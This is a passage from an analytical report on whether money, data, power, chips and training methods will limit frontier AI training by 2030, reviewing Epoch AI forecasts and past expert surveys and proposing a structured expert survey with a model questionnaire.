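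The table of limits for 2030 includes the latency limit but not the loss of efficiency within chips, which sets in earlier. Epoch AI mentions in a note that slow access to memory probably matters more than latency on current hardware, but does not model it, and this omission could affect the conclusion. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the largest run that stays efficient grows with the square of the training time. On H100s, that limit is about 2 × 10^29 FLOP for a nine-month run and about 9 × 10^27 for a two-month run. Newer chips and networks should raise both figures, but a run of the size projected for 2030 may need those improvements to stay efficient.

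### Comparing later estimates

*AI in 2030* (Epoch AI, 2025) extends past trends instead of calculating a range for each limit. If those trends continue, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP and 10 gigawatts. The report treats data, power, chip production and latency as obstacles that can be overcome until then, and investment as the largest uncertainty. The report partly fills the gap left by the 2024 study, but its argument for continued investment rests mainly on revenue growth, spending plans and the value that AI might create.

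The two estimates of compute for 2030 differ by only a factor of two, but the later one requires more power for a smaller run. Training length probably explains this. The 2024 study projected that runs would get longer, whereas the 2025 report notes that frontier runs seem to have settled at around two months. The earlier study estimated that 5 gigawatts would support about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. At the same rate, 10 gigawatts would support about 8 × 10^28 FLOP in two months, which is close to the later estimate.

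Shorter training runs also lower the power limit given earlier. Eight gigawatts for two months would allow only about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, a third of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the 2024 study's conclusion. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it would reach this lower limit about nine months before the higher one.

Chip supply looks tighter in the 2025 report than its conclusion suggests. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it lasts. Training compute would grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, while total capacity, growing 2.3-fold a year, would increase about 64-fold in five years. If runs did not get longer, the largest would then need 39% of all capacity. The 2024 study estimated that one run could obtain 16% to 40%. The trend can therefore just about continue to 2030, with little room for growth after that.

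The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds no fundamental obstacle before about 2030, but says experts disagree about whether shortages of energy or high-quality data will force developers to change their approach. The report bases its view of compute on existing analyses of the constraints, so its agreement with the two Epoch AI studies is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate calculations would be.

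Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chip rental prices rose and the large cloud companies' spending exceeded their cash flow, so both chips and money became tighter. The largest known training runs may also have fallen behind the trend of fourfold annual growth, which from 2024 would imply a run of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. The most expensive known run by July 2026 cost about $400 million, which would pay for roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the owned-chip cost in the earlier 50,000-chip example. Newer chips cost less per operation, so the real gap may be small, and developers don't disclose all their runs.

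Even a confirmed gap would not prove that a physical limit had taken effect. The smallest-limit method gives the largest run a developer could carry out, but the developer may prefer a smaller one. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it found a better use for its resources.

### When limits depend on one another

The chance that at least one limit causes a slowdown depends on how the limits are related as well as on their separate chances. Suppose that money has a 40% chance of causing a slowdown by 2030, data 30% and methods 20%. If the three are independent, the chance that none causes a slowdown is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one does is about 66%. If they overlap completely, data and methods cause a slowdown only in futures where money does too, and the chance of at least one is 40%.

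A shared cause gives a result in between. Suppose there is a 25% chance that new models will disappoint. If they do, the chances of a slowdown from money, data and methods are 85%, 60% and 50%. If they don't, the chances are 25%, 20% and 10%. The overall chance for each limit is still 40%, 30% and 20%, but the chance of at least one is now 59%:

| How the three limits are related | At least one | All three |
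|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 90% | 0% |
| Independent | 66% | 2% |
| Shared cause | 59% | 7% |
| They overlap completely | 40% | 20% |

The limits on money, data and algorithms overlap, so they tend to take effect together. A forecaster who assumes they are independent would overestimate the chance of any slowdown and underestimate the chance of a severe one.

Some of the links between these limits are well understood. As Epoch AI points out, developers need their models to keep improving to attract investment, so poor data or weak gains from new methods can lead to a shortage of money. Less money also means less compute for experiments, which slows the search for better methods. But a shortage of money makes a shortage of text by 2030 less likely, because smaller training runs need less text. In a full model, some pairs of limits would therefore tend to be positively correlated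 and others negatively correlated.

Epoch AI built several such links into its 2024 model. For example, it assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, since investors who pay for one will probably pay for the other. One link seems to have the wrong sign. Epoch reasons that developers will train for longer if power is scarce, so slow growth in power should go with long training runs. But its table lists a positive correlation of 0.5, which pairs fast growth with long runs. If the model contains the same error, its range for power is probably too wide. The table has the same problem for chips.

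The chance that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is feasible also depends on how correlated the limits are. If each range in the table of limits follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a limit allows a run of this size is about 50% for power, 80% for chips, 82% for data and nearly 100% for latency. If the four limits are independent, the chance that all of them allow it is about a third, and the run with an even chance of being feasible is about 10^29 FLOP. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance that all of them allow it is 50%. The smallest of several uncertain limits tends to be lower than the best guess for any one of them.

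Both results are too low to support the study's statement that such a run will "likely be feasible". Epoch AI can reply that its estimates are conservative because they exclude synthetic data and any power plants built beyond existing forecasts. Removing the data limit raises the independent result from about a third to 40%, so justifying "likely" would depend mostly on additional power and chips.

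### When one input can replace another

Taking the smallest limit assumes that a training run needs its inputs in fixed proportions. If a developer can make up for a scarce input with more of another, the method predicts a slowdown that is too early or too severe.

For example, a developer with spare compute could get around a shortage of human-written text by generating synthetic data. Epoch AI considers a developer that uses an existing model to write the training text for a new model trained with ten times as much compute. The existing model reasons step by step to write better text than it normally would, which takes about as much compute as training the new model. Suppose power allows 2 × 10^29 FLOP in total but human-written text allows a training run of only 6 × 10^28 FLOP. The smallest-limit method gives 6 × 10^28 FLOP, but the developer could use half its compute to generate text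 and the other half, 10^29 FLOP, to train the new model.

This works only if the generated text is good enough and doesn't take too much compute to produce. Epoch AI calls the calculation very speculative, and notes that DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system, as to train it. At that ratio, the developer would have only about 2 × 10^27 FLOP left for training and would do better with the human text.

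The developer could also train a larger model on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that, under the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer could use up to 3,000 times the compute that is optimal for its data before further compute became only a tenth as useful as it would be with enough text. A data limit in the table is therefore the point where progress starts to become more expensive.

Developers can use money to make up for a shortage of grid power in much the same way. Epoch AI estimates that paying for their own gas power plants and the electricity from them would add about 40% to the cost of chips by 2030. A company that can already buy the chips can afford that. But transmission lines take about ten years to complete and new plants wait around five years for a grid connection, so money can do much more to relieve a shortage in 2035 than one in 2028.

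However, the method can also be too optimistic, because a forecaster who estimates each limit separately may count the same money twice. A developer with $200 billion could buy enough chips for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, but only if it didn't also have to pay for power. If power adds 40% to the cost of the chips, about $143 billion is left for chips, which allows a run of 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP. A forecaster should check that the developer can afford all the inputs together.

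Training methods need different treatment because better methods make a run more productive rather than limiting its size. If training compute stopped growing while efficiency still tripled each year, the smallest-limit method would correctly show that runs had stopped getting larger, but it would be wrong to conclude that progress had stopped. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly without growth in compute, though. If it improved 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would take more than six years to grow twelvefold, which it used to do in one.

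## What past surveys asked experts about bottlenecks, and what they found

Estimates of these limits depend on things outsiders can only guess at, such as how well generated text can replace human writing as training data. AI researchers may know more, so it makes sense to ask them. But most surveys of them have focused on when AI will match human abilities and included only a question or two about bottlenecks. Few of the respondents are likely to have worked on frontier models.

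### Which inputs matter most

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on human-level AI, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited AI authors. The survey received 170 responses to 549 invitations, a response rate of 31%. The rate ranged from 10% for the Greek association to 65% for the conferences on human-level AI, whose participants supplied 42% of all responses.

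They asked which research approaches might contribute most to "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 48%, ahead of neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%).

Most of the progress since then has come from combining neural networks with faster hardware and large datasets, so the ranking was a poor guide to the following decade. Müller and Bostrom asked the question mainly to make respondents think about what such a machine would require before giving dates, not to produce a forecast, and they write that the particular options don't matter much. Some respondents also seem to have misread the list. About 30 ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two said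 the chance of such a machine would never reach 10%.

Even a careful ranking of inputs by their contributions would not identify a bottleneck, because an input can be essential and still plentiful. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, came closer with a question about how much faster AI would progress if all researchers had unlimited computing resources. They approached random attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 and collected 406 email addresses, and 164 people (40%) completed the survey. About 51% of respondents said the rate of progress would at least double.

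Doubling the rate of progress would be a big change but a small return on unlimited compute. In the earlier example of a laboratory with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output could also at most double, however much compute the laboratory added. Respondents who answered "about double" must have thought that something else would soon hold researchers back. The survey had no matching questions about data or staff, so its results can't identify what that was. The question also covered all researchers, though unlimited compute might help a university group much more, or much less, than it would help OpenAI.

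### Imagining the past decade with fewer resources

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked experts about several inputs to AI progress at once. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew 738 responses from authors at two major machine-learning conferences, a response rate of 17%. The next survey, conducted in 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), invited authors from six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

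In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much AI progress would have slowed if only half as much of an input had been available over the past decade. The five inputs were researchers' effort, the falling cost of computing, work on larger and more available datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving research effort or algorithmic progress least. But the averages were fairly close together, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

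However, the computing question described a larger cut than the funding question. To match earlier surveys, it asked respondents to suppose that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. For example, if computing became 25 times cheaper over the decade, respondents had to imagine that it became only five times cheaper. A given budget would then have bought a fifth as much compute by the end of the decade, whereas the funding question described a cut of only half. Computing might not have come first if both cuts had been the same size.

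The inputs also overlap. Funding pays for researchers, computers and datasets, and research effort produces better algorithms. A respondent who thought that researchers discovered most of the important algorithms could reasonably give a high figure for both research effort and algorithms, or for only one of them. Many more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some of them misunderstood the question.

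Even without these problems, the question would tell us about the past decade rather than the next doubling.

### What limits researchers' own projects

In 2022, CSET asked American AI researchers what limited their own work, rather than AI as a whole. It published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter account of the same survey and includes the statistical tests.

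CSET found email addresses for 27,172 authors who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Gelles and colleagues do not state a response rate, but if CSET invited everyone on its list, the rate was below 2%. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government. The median respondent took eight minutes.

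CSET asked respondents to rate how important several factors had been to the success of their most significant project of the past five years. It also asked what they would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled:

| | Talent | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the project's success | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| First priority for a doubled budget | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

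The first row exaggerates talent's lead because respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" against "large amounts of compute" and "unique data". Every research project needs skills, but many good ones need only a little compute or a public dataset. The budget question is a better test of scarcity because it makes respondents choose. But 82% of the academics used computers on their own premises, which their institutions had often already paid for, so they may have needed more compute without thinking of it as something to buy from a project budget.

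CSET also asked how often in the past two years a shortage of compute, data or available researchers had made respondents reject, revise or abandon a project. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and the differences were statistically significant. Compute mattered more for revisions, where it was about as common a reason as a lack of researchers but less common than a lack of data. About 76% of respondents had revised projects at least "sometimes" because they lacked compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

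A shortage of compute therefore seems to change projects more often than it stops them. A researcher can usually train a smaller model or run fewer experiments, but may have no substitute for medical records or a colleague who knows how to build a robot. These answers also leave out projects that researchers never seriously considered. One respondent wanted more compute but said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

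When CSET asked about the whole field, the order changed. This table shows how many respondents strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress over the past decade, or would do so over the next:

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
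| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

People who considered talent most important to their own projects thus credited the field's progress more to compute than to additional researchers. The two views are compatible, since a few very large projects could have produced much of that progress. But the same survey can be quoted to support either "talent is the bottleneck" or "compute drives progress", depending on the question chosen.

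Respondents rated each factor separately, and the five figures for the past decade add up to 202%. The drop from 59% to 40% is therefore not a drop in the share who considered compute the main driver, although the law firm Gilbert + Tobin treats it that way in a summary. The firm also mentions CSET's warning that self-interest may have influenced the researchers' answers. Researchers may well expect more from better algorithms because inventing them is their job.

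Anyone who wants to reuse or improve these questions can find the full questionnaire in CSET's public repository, *Compute Survey 2022*.

### Whether the CSET results apply to frontier companies

CSET's finding that compute is not the main constraint probably does not hold for frontier companies. CSET asked respondents how many GPU-hours (the same as chip-hours) their most compute-intensive project of the past five years used. So few chose the two highest answers that Gelles and colleagues merged those answers into one group, which starts at about 50,000 GPU-hours. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example takes 112 million chip-hours, over 2,000 times that starting point. The gap in computation is even wider, because the example assumes faster chips than most researchers had in 2022.

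CSET found little difference between industry and academia in GPU-hours or in concern about future access to compute. The industry respondents were probably not the people who train frontier models, since most people who work on AI at large companies don't, so this similarity is not good evidence that the results apply everywhere.

Within the sample, however, respondents who used more compute worried more about having enough in future, more often changed their plans for lack of it, and more often made it their first spending priority. If this pattern continued up to the scale of frontier models, compute would be a severe constraint there. But that requires extrapolating far beyond the data. The pattern could also arise because people who believe in large models choose projects that need a lot of compute and then want more.

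CSET does not claim that its results describe frontier developers. Gelles and colleagues write that compute constrains progress towards more general models, but that this affects only a small minority of AI researchers. In an opinion article, Musser, the lead author of the 2023 report, argued that policy should serve the whole field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models". The typical researcher matters a lot to the report's question of how governments should support AI research, but a forecast of frontier AI depends on the anomalous models.

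When respondents mentioned data in their written comments, most described trouble getting access to clean, well-maintained datasets. Such trouble can stop a robotics project even while the web still contains plenty of text. The comments are therefore weak evidence about when language models will run out of human writing.

The survey is also dated, because CSET sent most of its invitations in June 2022, before ChatGPT and the large increases in spending that followed.

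### Interviews with researchers at frontier companies

Two interview studies reached the people CSET mostly missed. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with every copy thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Research labour would then be 900 times as abundant, while compute for experiments and training grew at its usual rate.

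The interviewers first asked each researcher how long one of their past projects would have taken in this scenario, and what would have kept it from going faster. Most of the researchers named the time needed to run experiments. One said the company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Another stressed that real-world data is slow to collect in fields such as robotics, which would hold back even a very large number of AI researchers.

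The interviewers also asked how quickly AI companies would make a given amount of progress. Dividing the normal time by the time in the scenario gives these speed-ups:

| Researcher | Over 3 to 5 years of normal progress | Over 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 2× to 3× |
| 2 | 3.3× | – |
| 3 | – | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5× to 3.3× |
| 5 | 3× | 5× to 10× |

Forethought summarises the researchers' estimates as progress 2 to 20 times faster with 900 times as much labour, which is a small gain relative to the increase in labour. If the speed of progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, that power is between 0.10 and 0.44, so each doubling of labour makes progress only 7% to 36% faster. The researchers evidently thought that more labour could not fully make up for limited compute.

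The researchers disagreed about how far careful planning could get around this limit. The first thought that running experiments at the smallest useful scale would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while the third expected a tenfold gain. Estimates of the gain from allocating people and chips better ranged from 5% to 100-fold. The fourth researcher expected the speed-up to shrink over longer periods, and the fifth expected it to grow.

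The scenario itself made compute the most likely answer, because once labour is practically unlimited, little besides compute, data and time can run short. The interviews are good evidence about what would limit a fully automated company, but they don't show that compute limited these companies more than talent did in 2024. Forethought also found all five interviewees through its professional networks, and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

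The larger study is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people in 2025 and interviewed 25, a response rate of 14%. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the others came from industry and non-profit organisations. Compute came up as a possible limit on automating AI research in 11 interviews, and data in five. One researcher at a frontier company saw no clear limit except perhaps data, which they said "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

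The interviews can't show that experts consider compute about twice as important as data, because Field and colleagues never asked participants to compare the two. They asked broad questions about how AI would speed up AI research and followed up on the answers, so a participant who didn't mention data may not have thought of it in an interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Participants also meant different things by a compute limit. Some saw an engineering problem that more investment would solve, and others saw a physical barrier to very fast growth.

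The sample is also small. If the 25 people had been chosen at random, 11 mentions would be compatible with a true share of about 24% to 65%, and five mentions with 7% to 41%. But Field and colleagues picked authors who had written about the subject and asked participants to recommend others. Only one researcher identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have counted the same 11.

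In ten of the interviews, participants gave limited compute as a reason companies might keep their best research models to themselves, because chips that serve customers can't be used for research. These answers may be more informative than those about limits on future self-improvement, which are partly speculation, because employees of these companies can observe this trade-off.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the recent evidence, but they also have a financial interest in their employers' success, and people who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to join these companies. Changing only the mix of academics and company staff in a survey can therefore make its results more or less optimistic.

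### Whether scaling is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a 2025 report by an expert panel. According to Slashdot, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. HackSignal's *AI Researchers Challenge Industry's Compute-Heavy Path to AGI* gives the sample size as 475.

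The question was whether scaling is sufficient for one very ambitious goal, though news coverage treated the result as a verdict on the industry's spending. A respondent could expect another ten years of large gains from scaling and still answer "very unlikely" because they thought the last step would need a new idea. Someone else might give the same answer because they expected text to run out in 2028. A forecaster studying bottlenecks needs to distinguish between these two reasons.

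The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. It could mean pre-training on more text, or it could include reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before they answer. HackSignal describes the question as asking about more computing power for existing models, which is narrower still. TechSpot reports that only 23% of respondents focus on directly pursuing human-level AI, so most were judging a goal outside their own work.

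### How much the wording matters

The AI Impacts surveys provide the best evidence that small changes to a question can move the answer by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. A job consists of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. These are the years in which respondents as a group gave each milestone a 50% chance:

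| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the questions differed in several ways. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations. Others may have estimated when employers would replace people, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible.

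The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The others gave its probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about tasks, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

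In a third example, especially relevant to bottlenecks, AI Impacts asked one group in 2022 for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet the median answer was 10%. Only about 150 people answered each question, but the medians were the same in 2023, when 1,321 people answered the first question and 661 the second, so the 2022 result is less likely to be noise.

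Describing a cause may make an outcome easier to imagine, so people asked about a slowdown "caused by a shortage of training data" could give a higher probability than people asked about a slowdown from any cause. If they do, adding up separate answers about money, data and algorithms would overstate the probability of a slowdown even more.

Surveys can also define the same term differently. Müller and Bostrom use "high-level machine intelligence" to mean machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts uses it to mean machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The difference between Müller and Bostrom's median date of 2040 and the 2061 median in AI Impacts' 2016 survey is therefore not evidence that experts became more pessimistic.

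### How well experts have forecast

Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed survey respondents an OpenAI chart showing that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months, and asked for the probability that this trend would continue. The combined forecast, which we can now check, gave the trend more than a 75% chance of lasting ten years, until 2028.

This would have required compute to grow about 20 billion-fold, which Lohn and Musser later ruled out as too expensive. Compute has actually grown four- to fivefold a year, which compounds to between one million- and ten million-fold over a decade. Respondents had just seen a chart with a very regular line, and probably few of them calculated how much growth it implied. They were experts in machine learning, but they still made a mistake that simple arithmetic about cost would have revealed.

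Many experts were also overconfident. The survey included four questions about events that might happen within about three years, such as the arrival of self-driving cars. Of the 157 experts whose answers Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, 41 gave at least one event a probability of 0% or 100%.

Forecasts of what AI systems can do seem to have erred in the opposite direction. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier by the autumn of 2023. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences and journals, but Grace and colleagues found that this did not notably affect opinion. Of the 32 narrower milestones in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents moved 21 earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year.

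These revisions show that experts came to think their earlier dates were too late. The new dates could be wrong too, and some already look late. In 2023, respondents thought it would take 12 years before AI could replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper and 19 years before it could research and write one. Three years later, Chan and colleagues reported that AI systems could complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. This doesn't prove that AI has reached either milestone, but it would be surprising if both were still as far away as 2035 and 2042.

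Experts thus overestimated how much compute would grow and probably underestimated how much AI capabilities would improve. Different people answered the two surveys, so we should not read too much into the combination. But if researchers generally make both errors, they underestimate how much developers can achieve with limited resources, and their answers about how badly a shortage would slow AI are likely to be too pessimistic.

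## Designing and running a survey on bottlenecks

Most earlier surveys sent one questionnaire to many researchers and averaged the replies. In structured expert elicitation, which takes more work, the organisers choose a small panel, train its members to express uncertainty, often test them on questions with checkable answers, and combine their judgements by a rule fixed in advance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) discourages mailing questionnaires to many experts when the aim is to measure uncertainty. A mass survey can show how common an opinion is, but it is a poor way to estimate when money, data or methods will limit frontier developers.

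### Choosing the panel

No single profession knows enough to answer questions about all three limits:

| Group | Knows most about | May misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who train frontier models | What holds up current runs and experiments | Financing, and how typical their own company is |
| Data specialists, who license, filter or produce training data | Prices, quality and the supply of expert labour | Whether future models will need less data |
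| Finance analysts | What lenders and investors will pay for | Whether a larger run would give a better model |
| Trained forecasters | Turning mixed evidence into probabilities | Technical details that companies keep secret |

A panel of five to 12 people is enough for a fairly stable average, according to Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can distort the result, and beyond 12 each extra person adds little. They recommend inviting a few more people than necessary, because some will drop out.

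A survey on bottlenecks could use 24 people in three mixed groups of eight. This costs more than a single group, but it shows how much the result depends on who took part. If the groups put the chance of a slowdown at 10%, 15% and 45%, nobody should have much confidence in any one of those estimates.

Fame and seniority are poor reasons to invite someone. Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlate with how well people judge uncertain facts. It is better to choose people who know different things and to test how accurate they are.

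The organisers also need an analyst, a facilitator to lead discussions, and at least one specialist to help write the questions. The specialist can't join the panel because they will have seen the answers to the test questions.

### Confidentiality, financial interests and self-selection

The people who know most about frontier training usually can't talk about it freely. Field and colleagues told interviewees that they could skip any question and were speaking for themselves, not their employers. Interviewees could also review their quotes before publication, and the researchers replaced their names with general job descriptions.

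A panel needs further precautions because its members talk to each other. They can hold the discussion in writing under pseudonyms. If only one member works at a frontier company, the organisers should not publish answers by type of employer, since colleagues could work out who gave them. Experts can more easily avoid revealing secrets when questions are about the industry as a whole rather than their own company. Employees of a publicly traded company should not forecast its revenue, because their answers could contain inside information.

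Financial interests can bias answers even when people try to be honest. An employee with shares may find it easy to believe that growth will continue, while someone who sells training data has reasons to think data is scarce. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) call this motivational bias in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report on medical decisions. They warn that testing experts may not remove it, because a well-informed but biased expert can do well on the test and then have their answers given extra weight.

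Excluding everyone with an interest in the result would remove most of the people with first-hand knowledge. The organisers can instead ask members to disclose their interests on the consent form, recruit people whose interests favour different answers, and calculate the result with and without the answers of those who have most at stake. If the two results differ a lot, the organisers should publish both.

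Self-selection is harder to fix. Suppose 25 of 182 people reply, as in Field and colleagues' study, and 10 of the 25 expect a data shortage. Among all 182, the share who expect one could be anywhere from 5% to 92%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but the replies alone can't rule that out.

Paying people for their time and giving the study a neutral title both help to recruit a broader panel. An invitation to a study called "Will AI hit a wall?" will attract people with strong views. The organisers can also ask people who decline the survey to answer a single question, and compare their answers with the panel's. Field and colleagues asked participants to recommend others who might disagree with them, which is an easy way to reach people outside one circle of friends.

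### Turning a vague question into three good ones

Suppose a draft survey contains the question "Will data limit progress?" One expert may say yes because she expects developers to run out of web text in 2028. Another may say yes because robots lack training data today. A third may say no because he expects progress to slow by only a quarter. The question has no date, no measure of progress and no threshold, so nobody could ever show that any of them was wrong. These three questions are better:

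- **Quantity:** What is the largest number of pre-training tokens that Epoch AI's public database will list for any language model on 31 December 2028?
- **Conditional probability:** Suppose that by the end of 2028 a US appeals court has ruled that developers need permission to train on published text. What is the probability that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than 5 points during 2029? What is the probability if no appeals court has ruled this?
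- **Counterfactual:** Suppose a frontier developer had ten times as much human-written text as it has now, of the same quality. By what percentage would this reduce the training compute it needs to match its current best model?

The question about quantity is a good test of the expert because anyone will be able to look up the answer. But it is only a rough measure of the bottleneck, since the figure could be low because developers ran short of text, needed less of it, or stopped publishing the number.

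The conditional question comes closer. A rise of 5 points would be at most half the recent yearly pace, which is a marked slowdown. If an expert answers 30% with the ruling and 10% without it, she probably thinks the supply of text matters a good deal. But the difference may also reflect the circumstances that accompany a ruling. Courts might rule against developers when the public and investors have also turned against them, and this could slow progress for other reasons. The organisers can score only one of the two answers, because the other condition will not have occurred. A condition with a 2% chance of occurring is therefore nearly useless for testing experts' accuracy.

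Nobody can check the answer to the counterfactual question, but it is the only one of the three that directly concerns the value of more data. Cooke and colleagues suggest treating expert judgement as a substitute for an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. If the question describes that experiment, the expert knows exactly what to imagine. The organisers can also ask the same question about a small model and run the experiment themselves. The question uses a tenfold change because a doubling often does not reveal disagreements.

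Every question also needs a rule for settling it. Epoch AI revises its database and its index, so the organisers should state which version counts. They should also name two or three judges to decide the answer if the source disappears.

### A model questionnaire

This version is for a survey in early 2027. It is short enough for every panel member to answer all of it.

1. What is the probability that the highest ECI score will rise by less than 5 points during 2029?

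Money:

2. How much capital expenditure will Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together report for the four quarters ending in 2028?
3. If that total is lower than the total for 2027, what is the probability of the outcome in question 1? What is it otherwise?
4. Suppose one frontier developer's budget for 2027 doubled overnight, while chip production and everyone else's budgets stayed the same. By what percentage would its use of compute in 2027 rise?

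Data:

5. What is the largest number of pre-training tokens that Epoch AI's database will list for any language model on 31 December 2028?
6. If a US appeals court has ruled by the end of 2028 that training on published text requires permission, what is the probability of the outcome in question 1? What is it otherwise?
7. If a frontier developer had ten times as much human-written text of the same quality, by what percentage would the compute it needs to match its current best model fall?

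Methods:

8. Take the highest ECI score on 1 January 2027. By what factor will the training compute needed to reach that score have fallen by 31 December 2028?
9. If the answer to question 8 turns out to be less than 4, what is the probability of the outcome in question 1? What is it otherwise?
10. Suppose a frontier developer had only a tenth of its usual compute for experiments throughout 2027, but kept all its staff. By what percentage would the yearly growth of its algorithmic efficiency fall?

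The question about a slowdown from any cause comes first because mentioning a particular cause can raise people's estimates, as the AI Impacts surveys suggest. An answer near 100% to question 4 would mean that money is what limits the developer, while an answer near 0% would mean that it couldn't buy more chips even if it had the money. A small percentage in question 10 would mean that staff can largely replace experiments.

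The organisers can check whether an expert's probabilities are consistent. The answer to question 1 must lie between the two answers to question 3. An expert who says 20% overall, 40% if spending falls and 30% if it doesn't has made a mistake and should get a chance to correct it. If she says 20%, 50% and 15%, her answers are consistent and imply about a 14% chance that spending falls. If that number surprises her, it is worth asking again.

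Before the survey starts, one or two specialists outside the panel should answer every question and explain how they understood it. CSET did this on a larger scale for its survey of AI researchers. It refined the questions in interviews and then sent pilot versions to three random samples of 500 researchers, according to Gelles and colleagues.

### Asking for ranges

An expert who expects the largest training set to have 120 trillion tokens may be almost certain or may be guessing. To tell the difference, organisers ask for quantiles, also called percentiles. The expert should think the true number has a 5% chance of being below her 5th percentile, a 50% chance of being below her 50th percentile, or median, and a 5% chance of being above her 95th. If her three numbers are 40, 120 and 400 trillion, she is 90% sure that the true number is between 40 and 400 trillion.

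Experts usually make these ranges too narrow. If someone gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about two of the true values should fall outside them. Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts missed so often, or so unevenly, that a standard statistical test would reject their stated probabilities.

Asking experts for lower and upper bounds before a best guess may help, because someone who starts with a best guess tends to stay close to it and add only a little on each side. The protocols that Soares and colleagues reviewed all ask for the bounds first for this reason. To test the lower bound, the facilitator can ask, "Suppose it's 2029 and the figure turned out to be below your lower bound. What happened?" If the expert easily thinks of a plausible story, the bound is probably too high. The expert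 should test the upper bound in the same way before giving the median.

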